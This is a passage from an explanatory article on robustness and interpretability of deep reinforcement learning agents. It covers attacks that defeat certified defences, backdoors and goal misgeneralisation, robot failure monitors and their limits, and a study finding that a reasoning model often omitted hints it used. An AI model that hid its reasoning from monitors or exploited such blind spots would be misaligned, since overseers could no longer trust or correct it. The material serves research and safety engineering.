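| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |

The relaxation version also kept its full score of about 44,700 in Road Runner under attack, although only 47.5% of its actions were certified. In Pong, the PGD version lost no points under attack, but none of its actions were certified. An uncertified action may still be safe, and a better attack could lower the scores that held up here.

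The certified Freeway agent lost 4 points of its normal score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that an agent can be made robust without such a loss. They set aside the states in which a small change alters which action is actually best, which they argue are rare in complex tasks. In the remaining states, the best ordinary policy is also the most robust one. On this view, DQN is fragile because its training reduces average error and can leave large errors on particular images. Li and colleagues instead train the agent to reduce an approximation of the largest error, and report better scores with and without attacks.

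Korkmaz found that SA-trained agents were still vulnerable to her fixed perturbations. A perturbation calculated from an ordinary Crazy Climber agent had an impact of 54.6% on an SA-trained agent in Road Runner and 65.9% on one in Pong, compared with about 2% for random noise. She limited the perturbation's overall length rather than the change to each pixel, so it could exceed the range that Zhang and colleagues had certified, and her results do not contradict their certificates.

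### Certificates from random noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, obtain certificates by a different method, randomised smoothing. Before each decision, the agent makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and averages the resulting Q-values. A small change to the image can't move this average very far. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action stays the same for any perturbation no longer than

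$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Because the agent estimates the averages from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

If $q_1$ is 0.6 and $q_2$ is 0.5, the radius is 0.127 with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.0025 with $\sigma = 0.02$. The smaller radius does not cover changing a single pixel by one brightness level. More noise gives a wider guarantee, but makes the image harder to read and can shrink the gap between the two actions. Freeway agents tolerated noise of up to 1, while most Pong agents needed between 0.01 and 0.03.

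Stable actions are only a means to a good score, so Wu and colleagues also certify the total reward. Suppose each frame's perturbation has a length of at most $\varepsilon$, and the game lasts $H$ decisions. The median score under attack is then at least as high as a lower percentile of the scores with noise alone:

$$p' = \Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is the 16th percentile for 100 decisions, or about seven seconds of play. For 400 decisions it is the 2nd percentile, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the game gets longer.

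A tighter method lists every action that a perturbation could cause, follows each resulting course of play in the emulator, and takes the lowest score as its bound. It requires a deterministic game, so it would not work with sticky actions. Wu and colleagues applied their methods to nine kinds of agent. In Freeway the bounds were often close to the scores under real attacks, but in Pong the tighter method gave bounds above zero only for very small perturbations.

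Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that smoothed agents scored poorly even without an attack, because their networks had not learned to handle noise. They put a second network in front of DQN and trained it to remove the noise. They also built an attack that takes the smoothing into account, and allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel, about 13 brightness levels:

| Game | No attack | Standard PGD | Attack designed for smoothing |
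|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Testing only the standard attack would have made the Freeway agent look almost unaffected. Sun and colleagues still report that their agents did better under attack than earlier robust agents.

Recent work has extended both attacks and guarantees. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on image changes made with a diffusion model, reports that they did more damage to PPO agents than a PGD attack limited to one brightness level, with or without a defence. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that also penalises variable results:

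$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[X]$$

$X$ is the total reward, and a negative $\beta$ means aversion to risk. With $\beta = -0.01$, an average of 100 and a variance of 400 give roughly 98. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially against larger perturbations, but too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again.

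The older methods are still in use. The software library *RoAd-RL* (2026) includes FGSM and PGD among its attacks, and *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes the state-adversarial penalty among the defences it compares.

### What a certificate leaves out

Korkmaz's noise results suggest that an agent is unlikely to encounter a harmful perturbation of this size by chance. The danger is greater when someone can tamper with the images or when a sensor has a consistent fault. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that relies on a slightly wrong position and drives into a wall. The protection an agent needs therefore depends on who can alter its inputs and how its sensors fail.

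A certificate guarantees that small pixel changes will not alter the agent's action, but not that the action is right. A certified CoinRun agent could still run past the coin, and small pixel changes would not stop it. Even with every action certified, a Pong agent might still be following the opponent's paddle. If that paddle stops tracking the ball and stands still, some pixels change by far more than one brightness level, so the certificate for the usual screen does not apply. The agent could calculate a new certificate for the new screen, but it would only show that the agent's choice there was stable. A certificate also does not rule out a backdoor, since someone who controls the training can teach a policy to misbehave whenever a chosen cue appears.

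Robust training may even make an agent worse at handling larger changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments from 2023 in which certified adversarial training limited agents' ability to generalise. An engineer who trains an agent to resist invisible changes therefore also has to test it on visible ones and compare it with an ordinarily trained agent.

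## Robots and other uses outside games

Engineers who use these methods outside games rarely give an agent raw images and full control. MuZero chooses compression settings for YouTube videos from statistics about each frame, and racing drones fly from simplified pictures that show only the gates. Many robots that act on ordinary camera images learned mainly by imitating people. Researchers have begun to search the activations of these robots' neural networks for signs that the robots are about to fail.

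### MuZero in video compression

VP9, a video compression program that YouTube uses widely, gives each frame a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how strongly to compress it. Bits used on an early frame are not available for later ones, so the effect of a poor choice may only show at the end of the video. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a version of MuZero to choose these numbers. The agent receives statistics rather than pixels, such as the amount of motion in each frame and the number of bits used so far.

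Clips differ too much in difficulty for one fixed trade-off between quality and size to suit them all, so the agent competes against a running average of its own past results on the same clip. If the new result and the average both stay within the size limit, the agent earns +1 for higher quality and −1 for lower. Otherwise quality doesn't count, and the agent earns +1 if it overshoots the limit by less than the average does and −1 if it overshoots by more.

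The team trained the agent on 20,000 short videos and tested it on 3,062 five-second clips. At equal quality, measured by pixel error, its files were 4.72% smaller than those from VP9's usual method. A variant with an added incentive to save bits saved 6.28%. When quality was measured by VMAF, which estimates perceived quality, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The usual method exceeded the size limit in 64% of cases, compared with 20% and 16% for the two agents.

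MuZero ran 200 search simulations per decision in training but none in these video compression tests, because compression has to be fast. Engineers therefore have no search tree to consult about a particular choice. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic, and Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes an extension to how the program groups frames. Opacity does little harm here because the agent can only set a compression level. Its worst mistake is a blurred or oversized video, and engineers can measure both.

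### Drones that fly from pictures of the gates

In 2023 an autonomous drone beat human racing champions, using a separate estimate of its position and speed. It crashed in 40% of its races, according to *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2024). The drone in that paper flies without such an estimate. One network marks the inner edges of the gates in the camera image and discards everything else. The policy receives the result as an 84 by 84 picture, the size DQN used, along with its last three actions.

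Geles and colleagues trained the policy with PPO entirely in simulation, where drawing the gate edges takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second per frame. They drew 10% of the edge segments in random places to prepare the policy for detection errors. The real drone flew at up to 40 km/h. A computer on the ground ran the networks, and a conventional controller on the drone turned their commands into motor speeds.

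*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) removed that controller. Its network, based on DreamerV3, sets the power of each motor 90 times a second from a 64 by 64 picture of the gates and measurements of rotation and motor speed. The drone did all its computing on board and reached 21 metres per second (76 km/h). *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) had already used DreamerV3 to learn racing from pixels, but its real flights relied on images rendered from the drone's tracked position instead of images from its camera.

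In simulation, the policies learned to switch the drone's motors between full power and none. This can overheat or burn real motors, so Verraest and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt changes. The other safeguards mostly limited the task. The drones flew known tracks, and several earlier image-based drones had a software cap on thrust.

SkyDreamer's world model is also easier to inspect than DreamerV3's. It learns to reconstruct the drone's position, speed and orientation from its latent state, using correct values that the simulator supplies during training. Engineers can replay a recorded flight through a revised model to see whether these estimates improve. But like DreamerV3's videos, the estimates don't show which information the policy uses to steer.

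The software uses the estimated position directly only to detect when the drone has passed a gate, at which point it gives the policy the details of the next gates. In one real flight a small error prevented this update, so the researchers moved the trigger point 15 cm forward of the gate.

A drone with a readable design can also race at this level. *On Your Own* (2025) describes one with separate modules for vision, position estimation and control. The drone beat professional pilots in an arena with tracking equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

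### Robot arms trained by reinforcement learning

*GS-Playground* (2026) explains that robots that learn in simulation usually rely on joint positions or depth measurements, because rendering realistic images takes a lot of computation. Some recent systems do use colour images. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), an arm learns to pick up or push a red block using a wrist camera and readings from its joints. Its network has three convolutional layers, like DQN's. The researchers always placed the block within the arm's reach and the camera's view.

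*VE2VF* (Kowalski, Li and Lee, 2026) trained a robot arm on a real assembly board with a person in the loop. It first trained a policy that used a camera, then used that policy to train another that senses only position, motion and force. After about 50 minutes of training on three tasks, the method succeeded 95% of the time across those tasks and eight variations it had not practised. The final policy does not use a camera because policies that use vision tend to overfit to the visual conditions of training, a problem the Atari agents also showed when objects changed colour.

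### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs movements. OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, the models in the studies below, learned mainly by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations. Some VLAs then get further training by reinforcement learning, the subject of *Beyond Imitation* (2026).

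Imitation avoids the problem of a badly chosen reward, but it doesn't make the network interpretable or give an overseer a value estimate to monitor. Small errors can lead the robot into situations the demonstrators never encountered, where it may make larger ones. The performance of vision-language-action models (VLAs) also drops sharply after simple changes, such as a different camera angle.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

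A layer often represents more quantities than it has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. Researchers call this superposition. A linear probe can find a quantity that someone has already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for the separate quantities without a list. It rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a large set of learned directions $u_i$, using as few as possible. In simplified form:

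$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad \hat x = c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,u_i$$

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions are learned. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the active features.

Suppose $x$ is (3, 3) and there are three available directions of length 1, one along each axis and one diagonally between them. The first two can rebuild $x$ at strength 3 each, for a total of 6. The diagonal alone can rebuild $x$ at strength 4.24, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, but neither approach labels the directions it finds.

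### Switching features off

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features tied to events such as grasping and releasing an object. They found key moments in the path of the robot's gripper, grouped similar moments together, and ranked features by how distinctly their activity changed at those times. Then they set one feature at a time to zero and let the simulated robot attempt its tasks. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, with ranges where they tested several layers:

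| Part of the policy | No edit | Event feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, near the output | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language network | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action network | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the event features clearly mattered more than random ones. In π0.5's action network, removing features that were just very active did as much damage as removing event features, so the collapse does not show that event features have a special role. Removing features also hurt tasks other than the ones used to select them, which suggests that many are used for manipulation in general.

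An autoencoder could reconstruct activations accurately and still miss information the policy needed. In one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with its reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. So when they tested a feature, they changed only its contribution to the original activations.

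They also tried scaling features on a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in one layer moved the gripper further from the colour named in the instruction. They limited the strength of these edits because stronger ones could cause large movements and endanger people nearby.

### Naming features and detecting failures

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) started with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper about to close". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired, including on attempts not used to choose the name.

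The researchers held single features at a high value in simulation to test whether the policies act through them. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions barely moved the arm. In π0.5 the features moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction, so an engineer who trusted the names alone would have steered it the wrong way.

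The failure monitor tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, then combines these numbers into a score. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a monitor that used all the activations without naming anything. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm is in brackets:

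| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
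| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

For π0.5 in simulation, the named features detected 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after something went wrong. The real-arm results in the table are not clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little failed behaviour to learn from. The best variant detected 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid and raised one false alarm. With the cups, it detected every failure on the second cup but none on the first.

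A language model then turned the record of active features into a written diagnosis. For instance, if the gripper closes before reaching a bowl, the record may show that the feature for "gripper near bowl" was still off when the policy was about to close it. But the language model identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record.

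### Warning before the point of no return

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's activations can be used to predict failure while the task can still succeed. They recorded 500 attempts at ten LIBERO tasks, about half of them successful, and trained a predictor on sparse features averaged over 40 steps. For failed attempts, they restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state from which the policy almost never recovered, provided that it also almost never recovered from later ones.

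Before that point, the predictor's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for one using the original activations. The results on 95 attempts held back from training depended on the alarm threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

If a better robot succeeded in 95% of attempts and these rates stayed the same, the middle threshold would produce about 238 false alarms and 28 timely warnings in 1,000 attempts. Operators might soon start to ignore the alarms.

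The predictor may also be recognising difficult tasks. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for shelving a book. The ten published rates imply that a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 attempts. The 0.71 comes from a different set of attempts, but the two figures are close enough that a comparison within each task is necessary.

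Some features were strongly linked to failure. Of the 30 attempts in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, often with the arm nearly motionless beside a pot. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers rather than causes of failure, and did not edit them to test their effect. The activations came from the earliest layer, so the features may mostly reflect what the camera shows, and a detector trained on the images alone might predict failure equally well.

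### Whether a failure detector has to explain the policy

To stop a robot, a detector only has to predict failure. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a network of one or two layers that turns a VLA's last-layer activations into a failure score. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the activations lie from those in the training data, and checks whether successive plans for the same moments agree. Neither method explains the policy's choices. The results of Ahmed and colleagues suggest that detectors lose little accuracy by not explaining them, since their unnamed monitor usually did about as well as the named one.

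An explanation is more useful for repairs than a failure score, which doesn't show what to fix. An engineer who knows that the policy closes the gripper too early can collect demonstrations of that moment. But a diagnosis that is correct in a third of cases could easily lead the engineer to fix the wrong fault.

What the monitor responds to also matters. On two of the three OpenVLA task sets, 29% to 38% of the unnamed monitor's alarms came before the failure began, compared with 7% to 21% for a variant of the named-feature monitor. An early alarm could be a good prediction, or the monitor could have learned to recognise a difficult starting position. Engineers can investigate this without explaining the robot's policy, by testing the monitor on new tasks and comparing it with one given only the task and starting position.

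Even an accurate detector of failed grasps may miss a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal. In CoinRun's training levels, running to the end wall always counted as success. A detector trained on those outcomes would have no basis for flagging a failure when the agent ran past a coin that someone had moved. A method like the one in *VLA-FAIL* might detect unusual activations, but the agent's plans could remain consistent until it reached the wall.

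## What opacity means for the decision to deploy

Engineers deciding whether to deploy an agent usually have test results and, at best, a partial account of how it works. The argument from opacity is that test results alone cannot justify trusting such an agent in situations unlike the tests.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Engineers can test an agent only in a sample of situations.
2. Deployment will bring situations of kinds that the sample did not include.
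3. To predict the agent's behaviour there, engineers need a reason to think that whatever produced success in the tests will produce it again. An account of the agent's mechanism would supply one.
4. For an opaque agent, they have no such account.

If all four premises hold, good test results give engineers no grounds for confidence that the agent will be safe in the new situations. It may be safe, but the engineers can't tell.

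Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on how the agent is used. An Atari emulator produces nothing new unless someone alters it, whereas a kitchen robot will eventually meet an object that nobody tested it on. The fourth is a matter of degree, since researchers can partly explain some agents, such as the Sokoban network.

Critics mostly dispute the third premise, because a long and varied record of success is also a reason to expect more success. CoinRun shows why such a record may not be enough. Anyone who knew the agent was heading for the end wall could have predicted that it would run past a moved coin, but its scores on the training levels did not reveal this.

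### What 3,000 failure-free episodes show

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

An agent that failed more than once in 1,000 episodes would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. After 3,000 clean episodes, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. With no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. A single failure would raise it to 0.16%. Lowering it to one in a million would require about 3 million clean episodes, which would take one robot more than 28 years at five minutes each.

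The episodes must also be independent. If an agent makes no random moves and always starts from the same state on a deterministic emulator, 3,000 runs will be identical and count as only one test. If engineers adjust the agent whenever it fails and then repeat the same tests, a clean result is partly due to fitting the agent to those tests.

Most importantly, the limit applies only if situations in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the tests. Suppose 1% of deployment episodes are of a kind the tests left out. The agent might fail in all of them, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

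Including a few unusual cases in the test gives only a loose limit on how often the agent fails in them. If 2% of the 3,000 episodes are CoinRun levels with a moved coin, the agent faces 60 of them. Success in all 60 shows only that it fails in at most 4.9% of such levels. To establish a limit of 0.1% for these levels too, the engineers would have to think of moving the coin and then run 3,000 levels with moved coins.

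### The case for relying on tests

People use many things that they can't fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medical AI in 2019, and *"Just" accuracy?*, a paper on how AI should help allocate medical resources, summarises it. Doctors often do not know how or why a treatment works, and London writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". He thinks accuracy confirmed by evidence matters most. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing why. Engineers, too, approve many components by testing samples until they break.

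Explanations can also be wrong. Greydanus and colleagues had to revise their explanation of the Pong agent's winning shot. An engineer who trusts a plausible but false explanation may be worse off than one who has none but tests widely. Experiments can reveal an agent's goal, as they did for the CoinRun agent.

This reply is good but incomplete, because someone had to choose that experiment. In Pong, researchers hid the opponent only after a readable decision tree had made them suspicious. An explanation can be valuable because it suggests what to test next, even if the test is then needed to confirm the explanation.

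The comparison with medicine is also weaker for some agents than for others. Patients who take a drug usually resemble those in the trial, and a doctor can lower the dose or stop the treatment. A deep network may reverse its choice after an invisible change to its input. London's position therefore suits MuZero's work on video compression, where new clips resemble the test clips, but it is much less suited to a fast robot among people.

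Other objections concern the people a decision affects. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* grants that the human brain is also a "black box", but says that a patient can question a doctor about a decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports the worry that opacity makes it harder to verify that a system's reasoning is sound and its decisions are safe. *"Just" accuracy?* answers London on grounds of procedural fairness. On that view, a patient refused a scarce treatment may be owed a reason even if the refusal was medically correct. Procedural fairness matters little when a robot arm drops a cup, but the worry about verification applies to robotics as well as medicine.

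### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, arguing that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand. She reasons that nobody would need a neural network if a simple explanation matched it in every case. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which those are.

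Rudin also argues that interpretable models are usually no less accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary score used in American courts.

Pixels are not individually meaningful, since no single pixel represents a ball. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that decision trees do very well on tabular data but face serious limits with images and reinforcement learning. Still, practitioners in critical settings often prefer a simpler, more readable algorithm even if it performs worse, according to Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*.

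### Trees that replace the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a deep network and then lets the tree play. The tree plays, the network labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the algorithm fits a new tree to all the states collected so far. It samples those states in proportion to

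$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the most that a wrong action could cost. In the Pong rally that Mnih and colleagues plotted, this is about 0 while the ball is far away and about 1.6 when moving down would lose the point. The tree therefore learns mainly from the moments that matter.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses in a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. They used a solver to search all possible starting states in the upper half of the screen for one from which the ball fails to return there within 40 steps. The solver found one. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, there were none, so the ball must keep coming back forever.

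Such a proof covers every state, including those that tests would not sample, so it avoids the problem in the third premise. But it requires exact rules for how the ball and paddle move. The researchers did not have these for Atari Pong, so they could verify only that small changes to the input would not alter the tree's action. In both games the tree received positions and speeds instead of pixels.

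A computer can verify some decision trees that are too large for a person to follow. VIPER's trees had up to nearly 1,000 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't carry out the computations of such deep trees themselves, although they can always look up the rules behind a single action.

SYMPOL produces smaller trees, with about 50 nodes on average. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained them directly with PPO, so there is no network to imitate. Each node makes a hard yes-or-no test when the agent acts, but the training algorithm calculates gradients as if the test were a smooth curve. The researchers compared these trees with ordinary networks and with trees copied from them:

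| Task | SYMPOL | Tree copied from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| LavaGap (7 by 7 grid) | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

The effect of readability on performance depends heavily on the task. SYMPOL matched the network at balancing a pole and beat it at crossing a small grid with lava, but it failed at Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 points counts as solving the task.

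The trees also revealed a fault. In a grid world called DistShift, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task every time. When Marton and colleagues read its tree, they found rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and for avoiding lava, but no rule for finding the goal. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had expected. After they retrained it with random positions, it solved the new layouts, and the new tree included a rule for walking into the goal.

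Marton and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but it is closer to the Pong failure, because the agent did not competently pursue some other goal. Networks trained on DistShift failed in the same way, and a tester would have discovered this by moving the goal, without needing a tree. The tree was useful because the researchers could see from it what to move. They could do this because its inputs were already named objects, as they are for SCoBots.

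### Trees that explain the network

SILVER and ReShap start from images, keep the original network and explain it with a simpler model. Both use Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its input features. Suppose the probability of "left" is 0.5 if we know neither feature A nor feature B, 0.7 if we know only A, 0.6 if we know only B, and 0.9 if we know both. Learning A adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B's is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.4.

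In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended SILVER from simple control tasks to Atari. They reduced each screen to 16 features, grouped the states by their Shapley values, and looked for a state on the boundary between each pair of groups. They recorded the network's action in those states and fitted a tree to the results. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which give 36 pairs, so 36 states had to represent the whole game.

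*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) instead fitted the simpler model to every state in 1,000 games. The Shapley values no longer affect the fit. The trees kept nearly all of the DQN and PPO agents' scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. However, the scores come from the full trees, while the published trees stop at three levels, so readers can't inspect the trees that played.

People also learn little from reading the tree. One path chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. These features come from a convolutional network and, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, have no explicit meaning. A reader can therefore follow how the tree reaches a decision without knowing what its inputs represent.

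Agreement with the original network is also a poor guide to how well a simpler model performs. In Lunar Lander, a decision tree that chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78% of states achieved 45.6% of the agent's score, while a logistic regression that agreed in 73% achieved 198.4%. A few disagreements at critical moments can matter more than hundreds of harmless ones, which is why VIPER weights its training states.

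For the user studies in the two papers, Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 participants. Each person worked out what a Ms. Pac-Man tree would do in four situations and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The ReShap questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. These values fit the tree in the SILVER paper but not the one in the ReShap paper, whose thresholds are mostly far smaller, so it is doubtful that the second study tested ReShap's own tree.

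Even a well-matched study of this kind would measure the wrong thing for deciding whether to deploy an agent. Someone can follow three thresholds correctly without noticing that the agent relies on a shortcut, and a high trust rating is reassuring only if the agent is trustworthy. A better study would plant a fault, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels, and count how many people find it.

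### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each of the agent's actions against a safety rule and blocks those that would break it. It doesn't explain the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

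Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and makes ten decisions a second. It needs $v^2/2a = 0.5$ metres to stop. An obstacle is 0.6 metres away, and the agent chooses to keep going. That would leave only 0.4 metres at the next decision, which is too little to stop in, so the shield brakes now. The robot stops 0.1 metres short of the obstacle, regardless of what the network represents or what goal it has learned.

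This guarantee is stronger than any that testing the network could provide, and it covers situations the agent has never met. But it depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 0.67 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. If a network estimates the distance from camera images, an error in that estimate can also make the shield fail.

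The engineers also have to state in advance what counts as unsafe. That is fairly easy for collisions and much harder for goals, so a shield offers little protection against goal misgeneralisation. A cautious shield also sometimes blocks actions that would have been safe and useful.

### Run-time monitors

A monitor, such as the robot failure detectors, watches for signs of trouble and hands control to a person or a backup system. Unlike a shield, it doesn't need an exact safety rule, but it helps only if there is time to act and something safe to do. Stopping in place is usually safe for a robot arm, but a drone that cuts its motors in flight falls.

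Engineers also have to test the monitor. If it detects all of 59 failures, they can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of failures of that kind. The real-arm test with the pot and lid contained only 11 failures. If the monitor had detected all 11, the detection rate they could claim with the same confidence would have been at least 76%. A reliable agent makes such tests harder, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes needs about 59,000 episodes to produce 59 failures. Engineers can provoke failures to save time, but provoked failures may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

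Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can read it to learn what an agent was trying to do, but the text may mislead them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a model had used them. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A pixel agent such as DQN leaves no written reasoning, so investigators have to work from its activations and behaviour.

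### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by how people use them rather than how they work. A network used as a safety component in the electricity supply would count as high-risk, but one that chooses compression levels for videos probably would not.

Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its accuracy and robustness and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automatic systems.

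Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, providers must protect high-risk systems against inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include adversarial perturbations. A certificate of robustness to small pixel changes could serve as evidence of this protection, but only for changes up to the certified size.

Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

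None of the three articles expressly requires an explanation of a network's internal workings that people can understand. The provider of an opaque agent could try to comply by combining extensive tests, clear instructions, a monitor and a stop button. The difficulty is with Article 14, because people can watch for an agent's limitations only if someone has discovered them.
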